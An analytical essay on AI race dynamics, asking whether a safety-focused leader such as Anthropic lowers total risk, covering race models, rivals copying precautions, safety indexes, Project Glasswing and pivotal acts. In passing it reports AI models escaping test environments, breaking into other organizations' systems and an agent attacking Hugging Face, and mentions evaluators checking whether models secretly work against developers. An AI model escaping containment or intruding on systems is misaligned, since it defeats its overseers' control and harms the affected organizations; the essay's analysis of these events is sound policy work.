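Part of the disagreement is about whether a leader can commit itself to safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader would rather drop some precautions than lose. But suppose it commits itself to complete safety, even at the risk of losing. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the runner-up can then win with safety of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%.

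That changes if a third team is close behind the second. Suppose the gap between them is 0.1. Once the leader is out of contention, those two compete with each other, and the same formula gives the new front-runner a safety level of only 0.2. The chance of disaster rises to 80%, higher than if the original leader had kept racing.

So a binding promise can do a lot of good with one rival but a lot of harm with two. Gan's threshold follows a similar pattern, since a single rival always slows down in response to restraint, while several rivals may not. Amodei and Alexander could reasonably say that today's field, which includes OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers, looks more like the case with several rivals.

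The models also differ in what happens after the leader slows. In Gan's model, labs can't change course later, so restraint can't lead to a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reach a safe pace together, but only if the follower stops when it catches up. A company that wants its rivals to slow down too should therefore try to find out what they would do once they caught up, and give them a way to show it.

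### The missing question of entry

None of these models includes a reckless developer who decides whether to enter based on how safe the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of developers in advance, as does Gan, and the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Stafford and colleagues have only two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer by comparing markets of different sizes and considering the addition of a cautious public project, but their firms choose how to divide resources between speed and safety, not whether to enter. The models can therefore show what happens once a developer has been kept out or drawn in, but not which of these a safe leader does.

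To get some idea of how an entry cost changes the result, suppose the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' race hasn't entered yet and would have to pay k to do so, measured on the same scale as the value of a successful AI. It then expects s − Δ − k from entering and undercutting the leader, so the leader can keep it out with safety of up to (Δ + k)/e. With Δ = 0.2, e = 0.5 and k = 0.1, that limit is 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the entry cost.

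On this account, precautions that slow the leader down invite entry because they make the leader easier to beat. Expensive chips and scarce researchers discourage entry, which lets the leader be more careful without losing its place. If distillation and cheaper computing brought k back down to zero, the leader would have to give up that extra safety or extend its lead from 0.2 to 0.3.

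## Do rivals copy the leader's precautions?

Amodei's race to the top works only if rivals match a careful company's precautions, which would lower r, the risk each rival poses. Rivals have matched several of Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has matched some of theirs. The table gives dates for six practices. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff.

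| Practice | Who began | Who followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google after 8, Meta and xAI after about 17 | Government summits, then law |
| System cards | OpenAI, April 2022 | Anthropic, July 2023; Google and xAI, sometimes late | Public criticism, then law |
| Strict biological safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic, April and May 2025 | Google, August 2025 | Models became dangerous at about the same time |
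| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI pledged within days and signed agreements in November | White House Accord |
| Perplexity figures | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 | Public debate about limits |
| Delayed training run | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Escaped models, pressure from staff |

OpenAI was the most capable developer when Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and the two were nearly level by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's practices therefore spread while it was behind or roughly level with OpenAI. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can improve others' practices without leading, and this history fits that view better than his claim that being at the frontier makes a huge difference.

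### Safety frameworks

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger and promised to pause training if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a level required. OpenAI published its broadly similar Preparedness Framework that December. Amodei said in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, which is true of OpenAI but overstates what the rest did.

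Dubach warns in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused a race to the top, because shared regulatory pressure could also explain them. For the later adopters, the dates support his warning. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs in the week or so before that summit ended. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union has similar rules.

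No law required OpenAI to adopt a safety framework in 2023, but the British government was already asking companies for their safety policies before its summit that November. ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, advised Anthropic on its safety policy and also promoted the idea to other developers. Anthropic's example probably led developers to adopt frameworks sooner and gave governments something to ask for. Governments then got the slower companies to publish theirs.

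### System cards and biological safeguards

System cards came from Anthropic's competitors. Google researchers proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI expanded them into system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic published its first model card with Claude 2, four months after GPT-4's release.

Companies that start publishing model cards don't always keep it up. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published one. xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model to the public, possibly because rivals had complained that it was missing.

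Who led on biological safeguards is less clear. In April 2025 OpenAI added a monitor to o3 and o4-mini to block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI put stricter safeguards on ChatGPT agent in July. In August Google reported that one of its models might have reached an early warning level.

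Four months is quick, but these companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and each company had promised in its framework to add protections at roughly that level of ability. The spread of frameworks may therefore explain the spread of biological safeguards better than anything Anthropic did in May 2025.

### Outside evaluators

The clearest case of copying began in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else accepted them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12, in direct response. At the end of the month, the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

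Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

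Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI made the agreements with assessors but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides what each assessor can see based on what the assessment needs, and this can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to ordinary contract work.

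Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is embarrassing.

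Anthropic's evaluators have a similar problem. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company that worries about accelerating the field has good reason to do this, but the public then has to take more of METR's findings on trust.

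Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Both companies have now let evaluators in, but they will face a harder test when an evaluator finds something that should stop a profitable launch.

### Delaying a training run

OpenAI was the first of the two to slow its training in 2026. On August 18 Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported two days later that OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models. (Axios dates the training delay to September.)

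On November 30, Anthropic announced its own delay, putting off pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety from the teams that advance the frontier (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

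Losing six weeks matters when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, or about an eighth to a quarter of the six- to twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks American models have over Chinese ones. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though they may have had other reasons to buy.

However, Anthropic can keep selling and improving the models it has already trained, so the pause hasn't set the whole company back six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. That would be a bigger loss, but other accounts of the announcement mention only the training run.

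After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will now also wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei calls this restriction an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. The restriction is too new for anyone to have copied it.

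Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. OpenAI's pause was already more than three months old, although that day's news alone might suggest that the company was following Anthropic.

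Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI either. Each company could have delayed on its own, because its models had broken into other organizations' systems and its staff were asking for a slower pace. By late July, 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies.

Anthropic followed OpenAI's lead and published its own perplexity figures within a few weeks. Publishing such figures reveals something about a company's progress but doesn't require it to slow down.

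### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also loosened their promises, often because they expect rivals to be less careful. In 2023, Anthropic already allowed itself to drop its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. By early 2025 it had added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

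In April 2025, OpenAI included a similar clause in its framework, allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival did, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google wrote in its framework that it might follow its own rules only if others adopted similar ones. So this practice was also spreading between companies, and Anthropic had it before OpenAI did.

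These clauses make every company's precautions depend on its least careful serious rival. Suppose three companies take precautions that each would drop if a competitor went without them. If a fourth company enters without those precautions, the other three may all relax theirs, each saying truthfully that it is adding only a little to an existing danger. One reckless entrant would then have raised r for everybody in the formula for total risk. A race to the top could therefore reverse quickly, even if the companies had been sincere in copying one another's precautions.

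In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from version 3.0 of its policy the promise never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR described Anthropic as moving into "triage mode" and worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that triggers an alarm.

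*TIME* reported that Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Such a promise doesn't require a company that is behind to delay. Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead in November, so its delay arguably went beyond what it had promised. But rivals can't count on that extra restraint, because Anthropic is free to abandon it.

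Anthropic now sets itself public goals in place of the old promises. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal in February with a deadline of January 2027 and met it on October 6. The work is useful, and the goal is unusually easy to check for this industry, but a company can meet goals like these while developing AI as fast as it likes.

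### What Calvin and Amodei disagreed about

The loosened policy was one of nine complaints that led to an unusually direct public argument in October. After Anthropic's draft of a federal safety bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). On October 19 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered him at length two days later, according to Constantin.

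Four of the complaints Mowshowitz lists were about speed. Calvin objected to the computing deals, the heavy spending on AI research, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and noted that they came before his call to slow the industry.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments. It had also written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Amodei said the company needed flexibility, but there is probably a legal reason too. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, so a company has less to fear if it promises less there. Making promises enforceable can therefore discourage companies from making ambitious ones.

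The remaining three were about Anthropic's dealings with government and the public. It had told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew. It had also made the "second place" comment and circulated the draft bill. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled all three better and took responsibility, but he doesn't think even a well-run company should expect to avoid every mistake.

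In his defence, he listed nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. Four were its support for SB 53, the biological filters, the Mythos delay and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies. The others were an essay calling for stronger AI policy, a dispute with the US Department of War, support for export controls, detailed safety reports and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had substantial costs, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

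But the race to the top requires Anthropic's rivals to make sacrifices too, and Amodei's list doesn't show that they have. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has been withdrawing its support for export controls while Anthropic has kept to its position.

### What the precautions cost

A large company can write a safety framework or system card with a small team, and it gets some credit with customers and officials for having one. These precautions have spread furthest, although companies publish even these late when a launch is urgent.

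Biological filters are a greater burden because they block some legitimate customers and take computing power to run. They have spread among the largest American developers, but not always at the same strength. Embedded evaluators take up employees' time and might leak secrets or publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI quickly copied the practice of embedding evaluators but gave them less access than Altman had pledged.

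Delaying a frontier training run is the most expensive of the six precautions. OpenAI did it after one of its models escaped, and Anthropic did it after months of alarming incidents across the industry. There is little evidence so far that a competitor's good example alone can lead a developer to do this.

### Which companies followed

The Future of Life Institute's safety index is a rough check on whether other developers are catching up with Anthropic. A panel of outside experts grades each company using public documents and its survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, eight reviewers used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A score of 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

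| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 |

OpenAI cut its gap with Anthropic from 0.81 to 0.36 in a year. Google's gap barely changed, while xAI's and Meta's widened slightly. DeepSeek improved a lot from a very low score but still hadn't published a safety framework. This looks more like one close competitor catching up than the whole industry improving together.

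The indicators changed between editions, so small differences in score mean little. Publishing a lot also helps Anthropic's scores. The December 2025 scores came before Anthropic loosened its policy and before embedded evaluators were introduced. OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic, but the reviewers didn't think either was ready for AI much more capable than today's. No company scored above a D on what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling such AI.

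The effect of copying depends heavily on which companies copy. In the first invented example, five possible entrants each had an even chance of entering and brought a 5% risk. Suppose instead that two are fairly careful and bring 2%, and three are reckless and bring 7%. Total risk is still 11.9% without the safe leader and 13.7% with it. If the two careful companies copy the leader and halve their risk, the total falls only to 12.8%, which doesn't make up for the 2% risk the leader itself brings. If two of the reckless companies halve their risk instead, the total falls to 10.5%.

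The companies that have copied Anthropic most closely are probably more like the careful pair. OpenAI and Google hire from the same pool of researchers, sell to the same large businesses and already had safety teams. Filters are also of little use to a developer that publishes its models' weights.

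## Can a safe leader protect against systems built by others?

Most developers that have copied Anthropic's precautions were already fairly careful. If reckless developers are coming anyway, a leader could still help by using its own AI to make the world harder to damage before they catch up. People who work on AI risk call this defensive deployment.

In the formula for total risk, defensive deployment doesn't change q but lowers r, the risk each entrant brings, even if the entrant takes no precautions. In the first invented example, the leader's own 2% risk raised the total from 11.9% to 13.7%. To offset that increase, the leader would have to lower r by about 16%. If it also drew entrants in, raising q to 0.8, it would have to lower r by about 47%.

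### Karnofsky's minefield

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), a short essay based on Karnofsky's longer analysis, compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield in which a single mine could endanger them all. A careful developer that moves fast may set off a mine itself, but if it slows down, a more careless one may get ahead and set one off. Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy when he wrote the essay, and later joined Anthropic.

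He hopes that at any given time the careful developers will together be strong enough to stop the careless ones from deploying dangerous AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. A careful developer should therefore hold its system back until it is confident the system is safe, and then deploy it urgently.

In the longer analysis, Karnofsky works through the choices of an imaginary company, Magma, that is within a year of building AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Once Magma trusts its AI, it uses the system to patch software, look for signs of dangerous systems and do more alignment research. It also sells the AI widely, so that a rogue system would have to compete with safe ones for money and allies. An international watchdog tracks other projects and tries to shut down the dangerous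 ones.

He assumes that Magma and the watchdog are both good actors and trust each other, and admits this is optimistic. Even then, the plan could fail. Safety methods that worked on early systems might not work on later ones, or careless developers might put more resources into AI than careful ones. Attack might also be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. In that case, he thinks governments might have to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including threats of military force.

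### Four ways to use a lead

The least ambitious proposal is to find and fix weaknesses before followers can exploit them. A leader whose AI is unusually good at finding flaws in software can report them to its maintainers. The leader doesn't have to know who the dangerous developers are or persuade them of anything.

A leader could also help governments detect and stop dangerous projects. It can show officials what the newest systems can do, help design tests for dangerous abilities, and supply AI to search for evidence of secret training runs. Governments would still have to inspect projects and stop the dangerous ones. Karnofsky suggests a leader might sell its best products only to countries that accept monitoring, but this would work only if countries couldn't buy something nearly as good elsewhere.

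Burning the lead is more ambitious. The leader stops at the most capable AI it can still control, then works on alignment until its rivals catch up, with that AI doing much of the research. This is the central step of Alexander's Plan C. But the research mainly makes the leader's own next system safer. It protects against other developers' systems only if those developers adopt the results, or if the leader uses its safer and stronger AI to protect everyone.

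A pivotal act is a single intervention that stops anyone from building dangerous AI, permanently or at least for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long used the example of an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. An AI that could do it would be extremely dangerous if its developers had made a mistake, so they would have to solve much of the alignment problem first.

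| Proposal | How much of a lead it needs | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing weaknesses | A short head start over likely attackers | Software makers and users |
| Helping governments stop dangerous projects | A short head start for tests and warnings, dominance for using access as a bargaining tool | Governments |
| Burning the lead | Long enough to finish the research, over every serious rival | Rivals, if the results are to protect against their systems |
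| Pivotal act | Dominance | Nobody, in the purest version |

All four depend on the lead lasting longer than the protection takes to put in place. For software, defenders need time to find a flaw, check it, write a fix and get people to install it. If those steps took one, one, two and three months, the leader would need to be at least seven months ahead of the attackers. The lead also counts only from the day defenders start using the AI, so a leader that tests its model privately for two months would need to be nine months ahead.

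### How long the Mythos head start lasted

Mythos is the best test of the first proposal so far. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026, and on April 7 it gave selected organizations a restricted version, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the programme began with about 50 partners, who used the model to search their own code and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

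On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which presumably kept attackers from using some of Fable 5's hacking ability. Even so, defenders had this class of model to themselves for only nine weeks.

Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding them. The difference matters because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. A working exploit does help defenders a little by proving that a flaw is serious and worth fixing first.

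Defenders also had a useful tool before Mythos. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks during a joint project with Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. So an earlier model might have provided some of Glasswing's benefits.

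It is hard to date exactly when rivals caught up, but OpenAI had probably done so within five months of Glasswing's launch. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of the UK AI Security Institute's test networks, which was small and weakly defended. On December 1, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models ran without safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, but this network was much harder than the one Mythos Preview beat. Although the institute reported these results in December, GPT-6 Astra was already on public leaderboards in September.

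It may have done so sooner, since the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw, and the first warning signs came in late June. This suggests that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was already shrinking, though a single flaw doesn't show that the agent was as good as Mythos.

If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend in April, the best model from any other developer should have reached its level around November. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly reached it in October, although Chinese developers are normally some months behind the best American ones. Perhaps the whole field sped up, or Epoch's estimate was too high. Mythos may also have led others to work on hacking. In that case, defenders had a better tool but less time before attackers had one too.

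### How much got fixed

Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws it reports to open-source projects. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by May 22, about two and a half weeks before Fable's release, and knew of fixes for 97 of them, or 6%. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

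Projects fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month between those dates. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the other 4,458. Even if only half are worth fixing, fixing those would still take almost two years, which is far longer than Anthropic's lead.

Critics give even lower numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck had counted 202 fixes as of September 8 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so by this measure projects fixed only 15 more flaws in about two months.

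KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains most of the difference. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which the affected software project has released a fix, whether or not it answered Anthropic's report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its post by advertising its own products. The larger number seems the better measure of protection, since a fix works equally well whether or not the project replied to Anthropic.

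Neither number includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws without announcing them. Epoch AI found that the number of severe flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, spiked in 2026. It thinks some of the increase almost certainly happened because flaws have become easier to find. So most of Glasswing's benefit may have come from fixes that outsiders can't measure.

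The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive all findings, so those projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had to do some of the checking. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

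Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but KIberblick points out that this figure covers only the roughly 17% that outside firms have checked, and that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had published 34 by November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment. Curl may be unusual, but every false report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

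KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. The comparison with Glasswing is rough, partly because a small team can choose easier cases. But it suggests that a leader could get more flaws fixed by spending more on checking, even without a better model.

Another reason to hurry is that other people find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's register rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck also cites a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind many websites, that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Defenders benefit when someone else fixes a flaw first, but attackers can search the same code.

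VulnCheck has so far found that attackers used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with discovering, and it concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers may have left the others alone because they already had easier ways in, or because the fixes arrived in time, so we can't infer from this figure how many attacks Glasswing prevented.

### If the lead is less than a month

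The more ambitious plans need more time than Mythos provided. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare, and infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause for alignment research, and then "gamble on a pivotal act". CA23 thinks this plan is deeply flawed but grants that it is one of very few fully worked-out plans for lasting safety, and that it might be the best if the risk of misaligned AI were negligible.

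A supporter could reply that very capable AI would get much more research done in a month than humans would. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, while the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments and having people check results, takes as long as before. A year's research would then take about 3.4 months. The year or two of extra alignment research that Amodei wants would require a lead of about three and a half to seven months. A one-month lead would allow less than four months' worth of that research.

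The leader also has to know how long its lead is. If it plans a three-month pause but a rival has a secret model only a month behind, the rival will overtake it with two-thirds of the work undone. Careful companies could get more time by pausing together, since only their lead over everyone else would then matter. Even six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, would allow about 21 months' worth of research by the calculation above, but only if OpenAI and Google joined the pause.

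A short lead is less of a problem for fixing software. If OpenAI catches up with Mythos and OpenAI's safeguards hold, criminals don't gain much, so defenders have until a developer with weak safeguards catches up to fix flaws. A small lead can also help repeatedly, because each new model gives defenders another chance to look for flaws before attackers get an equally good one.

### Getting the protection to people

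A company can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but it can't make the hospital install the fix. Anthropic says that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Moody's found in October that flaws that attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

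Glasswing's figures for open-source fixes overstate how much protection people have. Suppose an attacker's AI finds ten flaws in a company's software, any one of which would let the attacker in. If the company has a 90% chance of having fixed each one, it has only about a 35% chance of having fixed all ten. At 99%, the chance is about 90%. A defender may therefore have to fix nearly everything before it is much safer.

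But software defenders have some advantages. They can change their code, and one fix can protect millions of users. Browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so a partner such as Mozilla can get a fix to its users quickly. If a follower's AI can find only the flaws that the leader's AI already found, fixing all of them would protect against it completely. Old equipment in factories and hospitals is much harder to update, and a leader would need help from manufacturers and regulators, and probably public money, to do it.

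The same goes for detecting dangerous projects. A leading developer can build monitoring software, but it has no right to inspect a rival's data centre, let alone another country's. It can more realistically help by letting governments test its own models. When Anthropic let the UK institute test Mythos Preview in April, officials got several months' warning of what other companies' models might soon be able to do.

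### A decisive act looks like an attack

Rivals have good reason to fear a company or country preparing to stop everyone else from building AI, a step known as a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that even intending one would make a developer harder for others to trust and cooperate with. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it will sabotage the rival's project, possibly by attacking its data centres.

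In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity between the teams lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain. If fear of a pivotal act raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, a lead that had been just long enough for complete safety would then allow a safety level of only 0.5. Planning a pivotal act could therefore take away the time the leader needed to prepare the act safely.

The best defense of the plan is that some rivals will race and sabotage even if the leader gives it up. That may be true of a few governments, but it is a poor reason to frighten the others. A leader could also work through governments and announce in advance what it would and wouldn't do. Karnofsky prefers something like this and generally aims to leave the world's existing governments in place. But he warns that asking a government to suppress dangerous AI might instead persuade it to deploy its own first.

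Fixing software causes much less of this fear, because a patch to curl protects Chinese users as well as American ones. Restricting access to the model that found the flaw is more threatening, since outsiders can't tell whether its owners are using it only for defence.

### Dangers that favour the attacker

Engineered pathogens are harder to defend against than software flaws, because immunity can't be sent out like a software update. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. Governments and vaccine researchers now aim to cut that to 100 days. But infections that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days if nothing else slowed them.

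Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. That reduces the risk from the leader's own models, but the same people could try another developer's. Protecting against them would take measures that work on many diseases at once, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling good masks and cleaning indoor air. AI could help design some of these. Most of the remaining work is manufacturing, construction and regulation. A better model can speed that up only so much, and governments could start it without waiting for any AI company to lead.

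How much defensive deployment helps therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose hacking accounts for half the risk from each entrant, and a leader's protection halves only that part. This removes 25% of the risk from each entrant, which is enough to offset the leader's own 2% risk if its presence doesn't attract anyone, but not if it raises each entrant's chance of entering to 0.8. If hacking accounts for only a quarter of the risk, the same protection removes 12.5%, which is too little in either case.

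## What observations would tell the views apart

The arithmetic so far depends on how much a safe leader changes other developers' chances of entering, which nobody has measured. Each of the three views implies a different value for this effect, so each also has implications for how developers, investors and governments will react when the leader acts.

| What to watch | If a safe leader keeps danger out | If it draws danger in | If shared limits matter more | Known in December 2026 |
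|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers within six months of the frontier | Fewer as the leader pulls ahead | More after each big advance | Depends on costs and chips, whoever leads | Three clearly, perhaps several more |
| Money new entrants raise after the leader advances | Less than similar companies elsewhere in AI | More than similar companies | About the same | Some have raised billions, but nobody has made the comparison |
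| Rivals' time from training to release | The same or longer | Shorter | Short until a rule lengthens it for everyone | Companies don't publish it |
| Rivals' safety spending | Rises towards the leader's | Falls, or goes to whatever gets a product released | Low until a rule requires more | One week's figure from one company |
| Investors' and founders' reasons | "We could never catch up" | "They proved it works" or "we don't trust them" | "Everyone else is racing" | Founders often mention distrust of the leader |
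| Political support for limits | Grows as the leader argues for them | Weakens while the leader behaves well | Grows after accidents, whoever leads | Much talk, no binding limit on speed |

A leader could keep start-ups out while bringing states in, so anyone collecting these figures should count the two separately.

### Counting who is close

In Epoch AI's scores to May 2026, four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model that scored at least as high as the best one from six months earlier. The Chinese company Moonshot narrowly missed, with a score of 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. That was above the top score in August 2025, which was 150 for GPT-5, but below the top score in November 2025, which was about 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

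*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to turn such scores into months. Kimi was five months behind when it came out, counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first frontier model that was better. It was more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, the last one that was worse. A straight line between those two models puts it about seven months behind. Moonshot is therefore within the six-month limit only by the first measure.

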